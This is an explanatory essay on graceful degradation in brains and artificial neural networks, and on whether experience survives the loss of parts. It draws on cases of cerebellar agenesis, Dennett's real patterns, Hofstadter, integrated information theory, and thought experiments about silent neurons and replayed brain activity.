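# Graceful degradation and redundancy in neural systems: what survives in function and experience when parts are lost

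## The question and the terms it uses

Brains and artificial neural networks often keep working after they lose some of their parts. Their performance falls gradually as the losses mount, which psychologists and engineers call graceful degradation. Some writers also conclude from this that experience stays whole when parts of a brain are lost. The evidence from human brains is mixed. More than half of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure under the back of the brain, yet Fiez and Stoodley (2024) report in *Small but Mighty* that people born without one are conscious and learn to walk and speak, though late and with difficulty. But injury to one small region of the upper brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord, can put a person in a coma. Fischer, Boes and colleagues (2016) found this in *A human brain network derived from coma-causing brainstem lesions*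 by comparing 12 brainstem injuries that had caused coma with 24 that had not.

The number of neurons lost is a poor guide to how the loss affects a mind. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that the brain has about 86 billion neurons, of which only 16 billion, or 19%, are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet that supports most of what people ordinarily mean by thinking and perceiving.

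### Three questions

Discussions of damaged brains often conflate three questions: whether the system still performs, whether the experience is the same as before, and whether it is still one experience had by one subject (a subject is whatever has an experience).

Performance is the easiest of these to observe, though the answer depends on the test. Fiez and Stoodley point out that people with cerebellar damage may score within normal limits on many standard assessments because they draw on spare capacity, other neural systems and their own strategies. Normal scores do not mean that they work at their best or learn new things easily. A more specific test can reveal a deficit that is not apparent in everyday life. Wu, Yao and colleagues, in *Absence of associative motor learning and impaired time perception*, examined a person with no cerebellum who could not learn a conditioned blink and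 judged short intervals poorly. Holding down a job is a very coarse test. Gazzaniga and Queenan, in *Is your brain really necessary for consciousness?*, retell the 2007 story of a 44-year-old office worker, married with two children, whose skull was found to contain a huge fluid-filled cavity. The job and family are good evidence of performance but only indirect evidence of the worker's experience.

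Experience can change while performance stays the same. A driver who cannot tell red from green may still stop at every red light by relying on its position. The reverse also happens, as when a pianist with a broken wrist hears a sonata as well as ever but cannot play it. So even a sensitive test of performance needs further argument to support a claim about experience.

"The same experience" also needs clarifying. In *The Phenomenal Field*, the philosopher Tim Bayne (2010) distinguishes specific conscious states, such as the smell of something roasting, from background states, such as ordinary wakefulness, drowsiness or delirium. Background states affect what a person can be conscious of and how they can use it. Damage could remove a few specific states and leave the background unchanged, or it could change the background and alter nearly everything. Bayne also argues, though other philosophers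 disagree, that someone who recovers from delirium may be conscious of more than before but is not more conscious, just as no creature is more alive than another. If he is right, "less experience" can only mean fewer or poorer contents.

Bayne distinguishes three kinds of unity in consciousness, using the example of hearing a rumba in a Paris café while watching the bartender mix a mojito. Both experiences belong to him, which is subject unity. Their contents also fit together, since the music may seem to come from behind the bar, which is representational unity. Finally, there is something it is like to hear the rumba while seeing the bartender at work. This is phenomenal unity, in which the experiences one subject has at one time occur together as parts of one overall experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* describes a simpler case, a noise and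 a pain that a person experiences together, and links unity to the ability to make comparisons. Someone who is conscious of both a computer screen and a car in the driveway can compare how they look, for instance whether the car is the same colour as an icon. If the two experiences occurred apart, the person could not make that comparison, even though neither experience had lost any detail.

Philosophers disagree about whether the word "parts" in that definition can apply to experience. Some think that a unified experience is composed of smaller experiences. Others think that it has complex content but contains no smaller experiences, so that when someone in pain begins to hear a noise, a new experience replaces the old one. On the first view, damage might remove one smaller experience and leave the others as they were. On the second, any change in content brings a different experience, though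 perhaps a very similar one.

### Terms for loss and survival

Graceful degradation also occurs outside the brain. A choir that loses its singers one at a time grows thinner and less balanced but keeps singing for a long while. By contrast, an old-fashioned string of Christmas lights goes dark when a single bulb fails, because the current runs through each bulb in turn. Kutztown University's teaching page *PDP Pattern Associator Model to Illustrate Learning and Graceful Degradation* draws the same contrast between people and computers. The contrast between gradual and sudden failure is the right one, but the page's claim that computers fail catastrophically at the slightest fault is too strong, since many computers have error-correcting memory.

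Two arrangements, redundancy and degeneracy, can produce such tolerance. In a redundant system, several parts do the same job in the same way, so one can replace another, as a spare wheel does on a car. In a degenerate system, parts with different structures can do the same job in some conditions and different jobs in others; the term does not imply decay. For example, stairs and a lift both take a visitor to the fourth floor, but only the lift will take a wheelchair, and only the stairs work in a power cut. The distinction matters for experience because a redundant part restores the old arrangement, while a brain that recovers a skill through different tissue may reach the same result through a different process.

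A lesion is damage to a region of a brain, or the removal of one. The most common kind is the patch of dead tissue left by a stroke. Ablation is deliberate removal, here of units, connections or whole layers of an artificial network. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, borrowed the term from biology in the 1970s. Investigators remove parts one by one to learn which ones a function depends on, and they learn most when other functions survive. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) lists other ways modellers have damaged artificial networks, including scaling the strengths of connections and adding noise to connections or to the activity of units.

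A higher-level pattern is an organisation that one can describe without listing every part, and that different sets of parts could carry. A traffic jam, for example, can stay on the same stretch of motorway for an hour while every car in it changes. For an example closer to experience, *The Appeal of PDP* (McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, 1986) describes an experiment by Richard Warren in which listeners heard the word "legislature" with a click in place of the *s*. They identified the word, heard the missing *s* as though it were there, and had great difficulty saying where the click fell. The familiar pattern of the word filled the gap in the sound, but the listeners' brains were intact, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the missing piece belongs to the system that does the filling in.

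Functionalism is the view that causal roles fix mental states, whatever material fills those roles. A common comparison is with clocks, which count as clocks because they keep time, whether they use a pendulum, a quartz crystal or dripping water. A related but more modest idea, common in cognitive science, is that different hardware could implement the same theory of a mental ability. Thomas and McClelland (2025), in *Connectionist Models of Cognition*, accept this in principle but note that some computations are much easier on one kind of hardware than on another. Because a brain has to deliver its results in real time, its hardware still shapes which computations it performs. Functionalism about experience goes further than either point, because it concerns what it is like to be the system as well as what the system can do.

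### How neurons and units carry information

A neuron receives signals from other neurons at synapses, the contact points between them. Some signals push it towards firing and others hold it back; when the push is strong enough, the neuron sends an electrical pulse along its own fibre to the neurons further on. Units in an artificial network are a drastic simplification of this. Each unit has an activation, which is a number, and each connection has a weight, which is another. As Thomas and McClelland set out the rule, unit *i* multiplies the activation *a* of every unit *j* that feeds it by the weight *w* of the connection between them, and adds up the results:

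netᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ

A second rule, often a smooth threshold, turns that sum into the unit's new activation. Learning means changing the weights, so what the network has learned is stored in its connections.

Such a network can represent things in two ways. The encyclopedia article *Parallel Distributed Processing Models of Memory* calls a model localist when each person or event has its own unit. One early localist model stored the members of two imaginary gangs, with one unit for each man. Deleting the unit for a man named Lance removes the link between his name and his age or trade, but leaves the network's record of everyone else intact. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activation across many units stands for each thing, and the same units take part in the patterns for many other things.

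McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton give an example in which four units represent the look of a rose as the pattern +1, −1, −1, +1, and four more represent its scent as −1, −1, +1, +1. Sixteen connections join the two groups, each with a weight of +0.25 or −0.25, chosen so that every look unit pushes every scent unit toward its correct value. With all four look units active, each scent unit reaches its full value of +1 or −1. If one look unit is silenced, each scent unit reaches only 0.75 in size, and if two are silenced, 0.5. Every sign is still correct, so the network still produces the pattern for a rose. The network can lose a unit without losing the rose because no single unit stores it. This arithmetic describes the strength of a signal, and does not show whether a weaker signal would mean a fainter experience in a system that had any.

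### Removal, replacement and the shape of a loss

Removing a part is different from replacing it with an equivalent. Suppose a surgeon could replace one neuron with a device that gave the same output for every input. The neighbouring neurons would receive the same signals as before, and every causal role in the brain would still be filled, so a functionalist would conclude that the mind was unchanged. If the surgeon instead removed the neuron and put nothing in its place, its neighbours would receive less input and the brain's causal organisation would change.

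An argument about replacing a part therefore does not automatically apply to removing it. It also needs the premise that either the lost part played no role in fixing the experience or the remaining parts took over that role. Redundancy can make this premise plausible for a particular loss, but someone has to show that the redundancy exists. Absence from birth is a different case again, because the rest of the brain has developed without the part. Boyd's *Cerebellar agenesis revisited* reviews the history of H.C., who was born without a cerebellum and died at 76. The absence was discovered only by chance, during dissection. This case cannot show what sudden removal would do to an adult.

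How a loss is distributed matters as much as its size. If a newspaper is missing one letter in twenty throughout, readers can still follow it, but if the same number of letters disappears as one whole page, they lose everything on that page. In the rose network, losing one look unit removes a quarter of the signal, but losing all four leaves the scent units with no input, and distributed representation offers no protection. In the 1920s the psychologist Karl Lashley presented data that seemed to show that performance depended only on the amount of damage. According to Thomas and McClelland, this result discouraged attempts to tie particular neurons to particular mental processes. For consciousness, the location of damage plainly matters in the brainstem and less obviously in the cortex. *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem* found no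 single cortical site that accounted for loss of consciousness. Even for brainstem damage, He, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury*, attribute coma more to combinations of injuries than to the loss of any one cluster of cells.

### Moral stakes and the main positions

The answers bear on moral status, meaning whether and how much a being's interests count for their own sake. Damage that lessens a subject's experience may also lessen how much that subject can suffer or enjoy, but a patient who can do very little may still feel pain in full if experience stays whole. If one brain turns out to hold two subjects, treating a single patient could affect two sets of interests, and one of the subjects might have no way to speak for itself.

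On the pattern view, experience belongs to a higher-level pattern and stays whole when parts are lost, much as a picture stays recognisable after losing some of its pixels. Others tie experience to integration, the degree to which what a system does as a whole depends on interaction between its parts. They hold that a loss can change or divide an experience even where behaviour looks the same. Some hold that experience comes in degrees, so a damaged brain could have somewhat less of it. Bayne rejects this view, and also holds that a human being can have only one stream of consciousness at a time. Against this single-stream thesis, some philosophers hold that one brain can contain several subjects at once, in some versions even when it is healthy and undivided.

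## The view that experience is a pattern that survives the loss of parts

Someone can delete many of a photograph's pixels, and people will still recognise the face in it. The pixel analogy applies this fact to brains. It is a common form of argument, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. A picture is a higher-level pattern, which its pixels carry together and no single pixel contains.
2. The same picture remains when many of its pixels are gone.
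3. An experience is a higher-level pattern, which neurons carry together as pixels carry a picture.
4. Patterns of both kinds tolerate the loss of parts in the same way.
5. Therefore an experience stays whole when many of the neurons that carry it are gone.

The second premise is true of many pictures. The third is a substantial claim about experience, which functionalists may accept and others reject. But even someone who accepts it can doubt the fourth, because patterns differ in how they respond to loss. Gas pressure is a pattern in the collisions of many molecules. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* (Gładziejewski, 2025) uses it to show how a short description can stand in for a great deal of microscopic detail. No particular molecule matters to the pressure, but if half the gas leaks out of a rigid tank at constant temperature, the pressure falls by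 half. If experience were like pressure, losing neurons would weaken it even though no single neuron was essential.

### A letter with pixels missing

A drawing shows how much the second premise covers. A black capital E on a white grid of 100 by 100 pixels could have a stem 80 pixels high and 12 wide, and three bars that are each 48 pixels long and 12 deep. The letter would have 2,688 black pixels, 576 of them in each bar. If a random half of the black pixels turn white, each bar keeps about 288, and chance will rarely shift that number by more than 30. The letter looks grey and speckled, but every stretch of it is still much darker than the background, and anyone who knows the alphabet can read it.

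Suppose instead that the letter loses only the 576 pixels of its bottom bar. It becomes an F, even though the loss is only 21% of the letter, less than half of the earlier loss, and every remaining pixel is still in place.

Random deletion would almost never do this. The number of ways to choose 576 pixels out of 2,688 has about 600 digits, and only one of them removes exactly the bottom bar. But a stroke kills neighbouring cells together, so a brain can easily lose something more like a bar than scattered pixels.

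The speckled E also shows that "whole" is ambiguous. It is still the same letter, but it has lost half its ink and looks different. The E is therefore a fair model if the analogy's conclusion is only that an experience of the same general kind remains, but not if the conclusion is that the experience is unchanged.

### Dennett's dot frames

The best philosophical basis for treating such patterns as real comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991). Dennett wanted to know whether beliefs are real, and he began with a simpler case, six printed frames of dots. Each frame has ten rows of ninety dots. A program filled each row with alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, which produces five black squares with gaps between them. Dennett called this pattern bar code. He then added random noise to the printing, at a rate of 25% in frame A, 10%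 in B, 25% in C, 1% in D, 33% in E and 50% in F. Frame D is almost perfect, but frame F looks completely random, and readers have to take Dennett's word that the same program produced it.

Dennett used compressibility to define precisely when a frame contains a pattern. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. A description such as "bar code, except for dots 57, 88, ..." takes fewer if there are not too many exceptions. On Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. Data with no shorter description are random, a definition he took from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin.

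A standard formula from information theory shows how the saving shrinks. If each dot independently has a probability *p* of being the wrong colour, the average number of bits needed to record which dots are wrong is

900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)]

For Dennett's noise rates this gives:

| Frame | Noise | Wrong dots expected | Bits needed to record them |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 73 |
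| B | 10% | 90 | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 730 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 823 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 900 |

Describing bar code itself adds a few bits to each total, which makes the description of F slightly longer than the full list, as Dennett noted. At 25% noise the bars are still visible at a glance, although the description saves less than a fifth of the bits. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse made the same point by compressing real image files. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reports that his six increasingly noisy images of a checkerboard, each 65 KB, shrank to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB. So a pattern of this kind fades gradually and then disappears, even though the frame still has as many dots as it did at the start.

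Dennett claimed that beliefs are real in the same sense. People predict one another's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires. Anyone can predict that a person will duck when a brick flies towards them, but nobody could do it by tracing the light into the eye and the chemical signals from nerve to nerve. Predictions based on beliefs and desires sometimes fail, much as bar code gets some dots wrong, but they are reliable enough, and save so much calculation, that Dennett thought they picked out a real pattern. He thought this pattern was in what people do and are disposed to do. Unlike the philosopher Jerry Fodor, he did not think it required matching sentence-like structures in the brain.

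For beliefs, this supports the pattern view considerably. If a shopkeeper loses some neurons but still locks up at six, hurries late customers and tells callers when to come, the behavioural pattern is intact. On Dennett's account, the shopkeeper still believes that the shop shuts at six, because having that belief consists almost entirely in behaving in these ways. But Dennett's argument in that paper concerns beliefs and similar states, and it is not obvious that a pain or a smell is also a pattern in behaviour.

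Whether two frames show the same pattern also depends on how much noise the observer ignores. Dennett pointed out that people sometimes want every dot right, sometimes care how much noise there is but not where it falls, and sometimes disregard it. Frames A and C are different on the first approach and the same on the other two, and the choice depends on what the observer wants. Brons (2019), in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, argues that the noise in a belief is part of its content. His example is Hanako, who believes that John drives a Toyota. The car she has in mind is green, with a long scratch on one door and stains on the floor from the day she was sick in it. "John drives a Toyota" leaves all of this out, as "bar code" leaves out the stray dots, but Brons holds that her belief consists of those details. His argument seems at least as strong for experience. The exact shade of a green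 or sharpness of a pain seems to be part of the experience, so a loss that spares only the general pattern may still take some of the experience away.

### Which pattern has to survive

Compressibility shows that a frame contains some pattern, but not that it contains the same one as before. For example, a program can specify the four rectangles of the E in 112 bits, since each rectangle takes four coordinates of 7 bits each. The speckled E needs those 112 bits and nearly 2,700 more to record which pixels are missing. The F has three rectangles and needs only 84 bits, so by length of description it is a cleaner pattern than either version of the E.

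McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, takes this difficulty much further. He points out that any set of data can be divided into a pattern and a remainder in infinitely many ways. For example, oceanographers find several patterns in one set of sea-height measurements. They attribute a simple ellipsoid to the earth's rotation, broad hills and valleys to unevenness in the earth's gravity, and finer patterns to tides and currents. McAllister argues that nobody has found a criterion that separates real patterns from spurious ones, so if any pattern is real, all of them are. That would make the pattern view far too easy to satisfy, because after almost any brain injury some patterns would persist and others would be gone.

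Some critics make a similar complaint by inventing perverse patterns that meet the bare definition. Andersen (2024), in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, replies that the bare definition should neither admit nor exclude particular examples. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, is also sympathetic to Dennett, but thinks that real patterns explain only part of how descriptions of the world at different scales fit together, and looks to mathematical structure for the rest. These replies may be enough to defend Dennett's general idea, but anyone who uses the pixel analogy still has to identify the pattern that an experience is supposed to be.

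Millhouse's *Really Real Patterns* narrows the choice with a stricter criterion. To find a pattern in a physical system, someone must first decide which physical states count as which states of their model. Millhouse holds that the more complicated this interpretation has to be, the less real the pattern is likely to be. *Distinguishing genuine patterns from simple human misperceptions* (2021), a summary from the Santa Fe Institute, gives his example of a spurious pattern. As a warning to colleagues, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives.

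An interpretation is simple, in Millhouse's sense, when the physical states that stand for one state of the model resemble each other and differ from those that stand for another. The small rose network still has a simple interpretation after losing one of its look units, because the rule "read the sign of each scent unit" still identifies the rose. Someone could also match a wrecked network to the rose with a long enough table of exceptions, but the longer the table, the less simple the interpretation. Proponents of the pattern view can therefore test a damaged brain by checking whether the interpretation that fitted it before the loss still fits without special allowances. If it does, the brain has kept its organisation to that extent, but whether it has kept its experience depends on whether experience goes with that organisation.

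Gładziejewski puts the search for patterns inside the brain itself. He proposes that people learn what the world contains by extracting patterns from their sensory data, and he scores a candidate model *M* of some data *D* by its total description length:

TDL(*M*) = L(*M*) + L(*D* | *M*)

The first term is the length of the model and the second is the length of the corrections it needs. For the string 0110111001101110, a model that repeats 01 eight times uses 2 bits but gets ten digits wrong, for a total of 12. Repeating 01101111 twice uses 8 bits and gets two digits wrong, for a total of 10. Copying out the whole string uses 16 bits. Of these three models, which are Gładziejewski's examples, the second is the best compromise between brevity and error. Repeating 01101110 twice would be better than all three, with 8 bits and no errors.

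He counts selves among the things in people's everyday picture of the world, along with tigers and democracies, and uses his account to clarify what realists and antirealists about the self disagree over. If the self is a pattern that a brain extracts from its own data, then damage can affect both the pattern and the brain's ability to extract it. When a reader with good eyesight makes out a speckled E, by contrast, only the letter is degraded.

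### Coarse-grained copies of a person

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter applied the pattern view to the loss of an entire brain. In *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), he wrote about the death of his wife, Carol, and argued that people who know someone very well carry a coarse-grained copy of that person in their own brains, which keeps the large-scale organisation of the original but not the fine detail. Hofstadter took a self to be an abstract pattern that refers to itself, so he could hold that something of Carol's inner life continued in him after her death, at a much lower resolution.

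His earlier piece "The Location of Meaning" helps explain why he found this plausible. In the passage on the page *When Is One Thing Not Always the Same?*, he observes that large chunks of a piece of music carry its emotional meaning, that no single note does, and that the notes in a chunk need not be adjacent.

Coarse-graining the letter means replacing each block of 4 by 4 pixels with a single square whose shade is the average of the sixteen. If the strokes line up with the blocks, the 2,688 black pixels of the intact E become 168 black squares on a grid of 25 by 25, and the result is still obviously an E. Averaging also helps with the speckled version, since it smooths the specks into an even grey. But if the letter were an É with a hairline accent, the accent would fade to a smudge, which in French can change the word.

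The method works well when the fine detail is dispensable, but it is hard to know which details of a person are dispensable. Hofstadter accepted that the copy was only partial, so his claim that some of the pattern survives is weaker than the conclusion of the pixel analogy. A sceptic can also reply that Hofstadter's rich model of his wife let him imagine what she would have said and felt, but had no experiences of its own.

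### What the analogy assumes

The half-deleted E is a good model for a damaged brain only if five conditions also hold for the brain: the parts are interchangeable, the loss is scattered, the parts do not interact, an outside viewer judges the result, and there is only one picture.

Black pixels in the same line differ only in position, so it hardly matters which of them are lost. Neurons differ in kind and in what they connect to, and the contrast between a missing cerebellum and a small injury to the upper brainstem suggests that some are much harder to do without than others. The analogy fits a thin, even loss across one large population of similar neurons fairly well, but it doesn't fit a stroke that damages one place.

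Pixels also have no effect on one another, so deleting one changes only that spot. In another of Dennett's examples, the Game of Life, the parts do interact. The mathematician John Conway invented the game, which takes place on a grid of cells that are each on or off. If exactly two of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is at the next tick. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on, and with any other number it will be off. Under this rule some groups of cells behave like moving objects. The simplest is the glider, a group of five lit cells that travels diagonally across the grid. Gliders are not part of the rule, but anyone who tracks them can predict the grid with much less work, so they are real patterns by Dennett's criterion.

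In one of its shapes, a glider has a row of three lit cells, a fourth directly above the right-hand end of the row, and a fifth one row higher, in line with the middle cell. Switching off any one of the five destroys the glider. Depending on which cell is lost, the remaining four either die out within three ticks or turn into shapes that stay in one place. A still picture of those four cells would look a lot like a glider, but the resemblance wouldn't help predict what they do next.

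A pattern of five cells has no room for spares, but a larger one could include some. Interactions between cells can also repair damage. Dennett quotes a description of an "eater", a configuration that destroys a passing glider, loses part of itself in the process and then grows it back. He also imagined a chess-playing computer on the same grid, made of about ten trillion cells, and noted that stray debris could break it before it finished a game. How a pattern responds to loss therefore depends on how its parts affect one another, which the pixel analogy leaves out.

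The assumption that there is one picture matters more for a brain than for a photograph. It makes a great deal of difference whether a divided brain has one experience or two, while it matters little whether people call a torn photograph one picture or two. Pixels that lie side by side also don't have to belong to a single experience. Theorists who tie experience to integration illustrate this with a camera chip, whose sensors record a whole scene without affecting one another.

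The speckled E is readable because a person with an undamaged visual system looks at it and fills in what is missing. If an experience needed a viewer too, there would have to be someone inside the head, whose own experience would then need explaining. Dennett himself rejected the idea of an inner viewer. He and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne argued that the brain has no single place where everything comes together for consciousness.

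Functionalists can reply that a pattern is defined by what it does, so it doesn't need an observer. A machine that sorts parcels by the letter on the label would still put a speckled E in the E bin with nobody in the warehouse. Dennett makes a similar point about beliefs in a footnote, where he argues that finding a pattern that supports predictions is already finding a causal power. A sign that offers a free lunch draws different crowds in New York and Tokyo, and what the sign means to passers-by predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of the lettering does.

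Other parts of Dennett's account fit this reply less well. He held that patterns have a "loose but unbreakable link to observers", since a pattern is by definition something an observer could recognise. He also thought that two interpreters of the same person, whom he calls Ella, could be equally successful in the long run and still disagree about some of her beliefs, with no deeper fact about which of them was right. Many people could accept that about beliefs, but it is much harder to accept that whether Ella is in pain might depend on which pattern an observer finds convenient. A functionalist about experience would do better to keep Dennett's point about causal powers and drop the link to observers.

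The reply answers the objection about the viewer, but it now requires the old causal roles to survive. In the warehouse, only the label is damaged, and the machine that reads it works perfectly. In an injured brain, the parts that produce a pattern and the parts that respond to it belong to the same damaged organ. The functionalist therefore still has to show that the old roles survived the loss, even if the remaining pattern looks recognisable to someone else.

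## The view that unified experience depends on how the parts interact

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James imagined twelve men who are each told one word of a twelve-word sentence. James thought the group would have no consciousness of the whole sentence, whether the men lined up or huddled together, and however hard each concentrated on his word. He was arguing against the theory that a mind is made up of smaller bits of mind.

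James's group tolerates losses well. If one man leaves, the other eleven keep thinking about their words as before, and anyone who wrote those words down in order could probably guess the missing one.

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi made a similar point with a digital camera. Its chip has a million photodiodes, each of which registers only whether the light falling on it is above a threshold. Together they can be in 2^1,000,000 states, which is a great deal of information, but no photodiode affects any other. Someone could cut the chip into a million pieces, leave each piece where it was, and still get the same picture. Tononi finds it hard to imagine that such a chip has vivid experiences. A person, by contrast, sees the left and right halves of a scene together, and cutting the connections between brain regions has large effects.

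The chip's photodiodes work independently, so it survives losing some of them just as it survives being cut up. When a tenth of them fail, the rest keep recording as before. If a system survives the loss of parts only because its parts are independent, its robustness is not evidence that it is unified. This is a serious problem for the pixel analogy, since pixels are independent too. Some robust systems may still be unified, because a system can also be robust when its parts repair or replace one another.

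Interaction alone may not be enough for unity either. If each of James's men whispers all the words he has heard to the next man, the twelfth will be conscious of the whole sentence, but it is still doubtful that the group will be. A theory of this kind therefore has to specify what sort of interaction matters, and how much of it.

### Integrated information theory

Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) is the most detailed attempt to explain unified experience by how the parts of a system interact. Its proponents start with features they think every experience has, such as unity, and try to work out what a physical system must be like to have them. One motive for the theory is that behaviour is a poor guide to consciousness in the hardest cases. Tononi and Koch (2015) note that people usually attribute consciousness to anyone who can describe their feelings, but are less confident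 about infants and patients with severe brain injuries.

IIT's central quantity is Φ (phi), the information that a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. In early versions of the theory, "information" means how much a system's present state narrows down what its previous state could have been, given how its parts work. Later versions use more complicated measures, but the early one is enough to show the idea.

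Take two units, A and B, each of which is either on (1) or off (0). If all four joint states are equally likely beforehand, finding out which one the system was in a moment ago is worth 2 bits, because log₂ 4 = 2. The units could follow either of two rules:

| State a moment ago (A, B) | State now if each unit copies itself | State now if each unit copies the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
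| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Under both rules, every present state has exactly one possible predecessor, so the whole system carries 2 bits of information about its past. The rules differ in how much information the units carry separately, which is calculated by treating any input from the other unit as random noise.

If each unit copies itself, A's present state gives 1 bit of information about its previous state, and the same is true of B. The parts carry 2 bits between them, so integration is 2 − 2 = 0. This system is in effect a camera with two photodiodes. If each unit instead copies the other, A's present state gives no information about A's own past, because it came entirely from B. Each part alone carries 0 bits, so integration is 2 − 0 = 2.

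If B is removed from the system without integration, where each unit copies itself, A still carries its 1 bit, so half the information survives. In the integrated system, where each unit copies the other, A loses its only input when B is removed, so no information survives. Of these two examples, only the system without integration degrades gracefully.

A larger system can be divided in many ways, and IIT uses the division that loses the least information, after adjusting for the size of the parts. A system made of two halves that don't affect each other therefore has a Φ of zero, however active each half is. Later versions also require influence to run in both directions across every division, so a network that only passes signals forward has a Φ of zero too. The small rose network would be one example, because its scent units send nothing back to its look units. Its tolerance of losses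 therefore involves no integration in IIT's sense.

According to IIT, a system's Φ is the amount of consciousness it has, and the detailed structure of its causal relations determines what its experience is like. Under the theory, conscious systems also cannot overlap, so if each of James's men is more integrated than the group, the group is not an additional conscious subject.

### Neurons that stay silent

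IIT implies that disabling a neuron can change an experience even if the neuron was not firing. For example, if both units in the pair that copy each other are off, A's being off means that B was off a moment ago, and B's being off means the same about A, so integration is 2 bits. If B is then disabled so that it can never come on, both units are still off, but A's state no longer rules anything out, because its input could not have been on. Integration falls from 2 bits to 0 without any change in activity.

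A smoke alarm works in the same way. A cook can infer from its silence that nothing is burning only if the battery is good, because an alarm with a flat battery is silent whether or not there is a fire.

A thought experiment about deleting neurons makes this consequence hard to accept. Suppose Maria is about to taste a lemon, and a surgeon knows which of her neurons will not fire in the next second. The surgeon removes them all just before she tastes it. If we ignore any influence that neurons have without firing, the remaining neurons receive the same signals they would have received anyway and fire at the same times. Maria still winces and says the lemon is sour. If her experience is different, the difference must come from what the missing neurons would have done in circumstances that never arose.

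If actual firing determines experience, Maria's experience is unchanged, and this would be an ideal case for the pattern view. A brain could lose a large share of its neurons with no effect on what the person felt. But the surgeon's choice of neurons is safe only for that second and that course of events. If the phone rings unexpectedly, Maria may need some of the missing neurons to hear it. Real injuries destroy neurons whether or not they were about to fire, so the case gives very little reassurance about ordinary brain damage.

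Defenders of integrated information theory (IIT) can reply that what a neuron is able to do is a real physical fact about it, even while it is inactive. Similarly, a silent smoke alarm with a working battery has an ability that one with a dead battery lacks. But that ability matters to a cook because there might be a fire later. It is much less obvious that a neuron's unused ability could change how a lemon tastes now.

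But functionalists cannot simply take the surgeon's side, because a causal role normally includes what a state would do in other conditions as well as what it actually does. A state that would not have made someone pull their hand off a stove, however hot it was, would not fill the usual role of pain. So the disagreement over silent neurons is about whether experience depends only on what happens in a brain or also on what could have happened. Maria's report cannot settle this, because she would say the same thing either way.

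### Replaying a brain's activity

Maria's surgeon preserves the firing while removing some of the brain's abilities. *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) describes a thought experiment that also preserves all the firing but removes the causal connections between neurons. It is based on an older philosophical story by Arnold Zuboff and on real laboratory methods. Experimenters have recorded a squid neuron's electrical pulse and played it back into the same neuron, and the next cell responded almost exactly as it had to the original pulse.

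In the thought experiment, a woman sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while a machine records each time any neuron in her brain fires. The machine later replays the recording through electrodes that force each neuron to fire exactly when it did before and override every signal from other neurons. Her motor neurons fire as before, so she presses the button again. Gidon and colleagues ask whether she sees green during the replay.

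If the woman does not see green during the replay, we have to explain why the same firing produced an experience the first time but not the second. If she does, the experimenters make two further changes. First, they use light to block every synapse, so that no neuron can influence another, and run the replay again. The firing does not change, because the machine was already controlling every neuron. Then they cut out her visual cortex, keep it alive beside her, and replay the recording into both the cortex and the rest of her brain. Each neuron still fires on time, and she still presses the button. If she still sees green, more cuts should make no difference, and an experience could eventually belong to single neurons scattered over a wide area.

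According to Gidon and colleagues, IIT implies that the woman loses consciousness as soon as the replay begins. Her synapses still work then, but the machine prevents her neurons from affecting one another, so her brain is in effect a camera chip in which each neuron records its own part of the scene. On theories that attribute consciousness to the brain's electromagnetic field, she could stay conscious until the surgery, which changes the field's shape. Gidon and colleagues think that many other theories, including several functionalist ones, don't rule out consciousness in the scattered brain.

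They may be too generous to functionalism here. During the replay, a neuron no longer makes its neighbour fire, and the neighbour would fire at the same time without it. Because the neurons have lost their causal roles, a functionalist has a good reason to deny that the woman sees green. By contrast, replacing a neuron with an equivalent device changes the material but keeps the causal role. One can therefore claim that experience requires interaction without accepting IIT.

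Gidon and colleagues also offer a comparison that favours the other answer. If a machine replayed the activity of every muscle cell in a heart, the heart would pump blood even though its cells no longer triggered one another. They ask why consciousness should be different. A defender of the interaction view can answer that pumping is an effect on blood, which moves regardless of what makes the muscle contract. The two sides disagree about whether experience is an effect of that sort or consists in the causal activity itself.

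The thought experiment matters for claims about damage because the woman still presses the button at the right moment with her synapses blocked and her visual cortex on a table. If experience requires interaction, even a complete match in firing and behaviour would not show that her experience had survived.

Part of the question could in principle be tested. Electrodes implanted in the visual cortex already let some blind people see spots of light and even colours. Gidon and colleagues point out that if interaction is essential, adding electrodes should enrich the picture only up to a limit, beyond which the electrodes control so many neurons that the person sees less.

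### Systems that are both robust and integrated

Error correction can test whether a system has to choose between robustness and integration, as the camera chip and the pair of units that copy each other might suggest. To protect the numbers 3 and 2, someone can treat them as the line *y* = 3 + 2*x* and write down its height at *x* = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives 5, 7, 9 and 11. Any two heights are enough to reconstruct the line, so the message survives the loss of half the list. Each height also depends on both original numbers. Reed–Solomon codes, which protect the data on CDs and DVDs, apply the same idea with curves and a different kind of arithmetic.

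But the four heights on the list, like photodiodes, do not affect one another. Information can be spread across many parts without the parts being integrated, so a scratched disc that still plays is no better a model of a unified mind than a damaged photograph. Any interaction happens in the circuit that does the coding.

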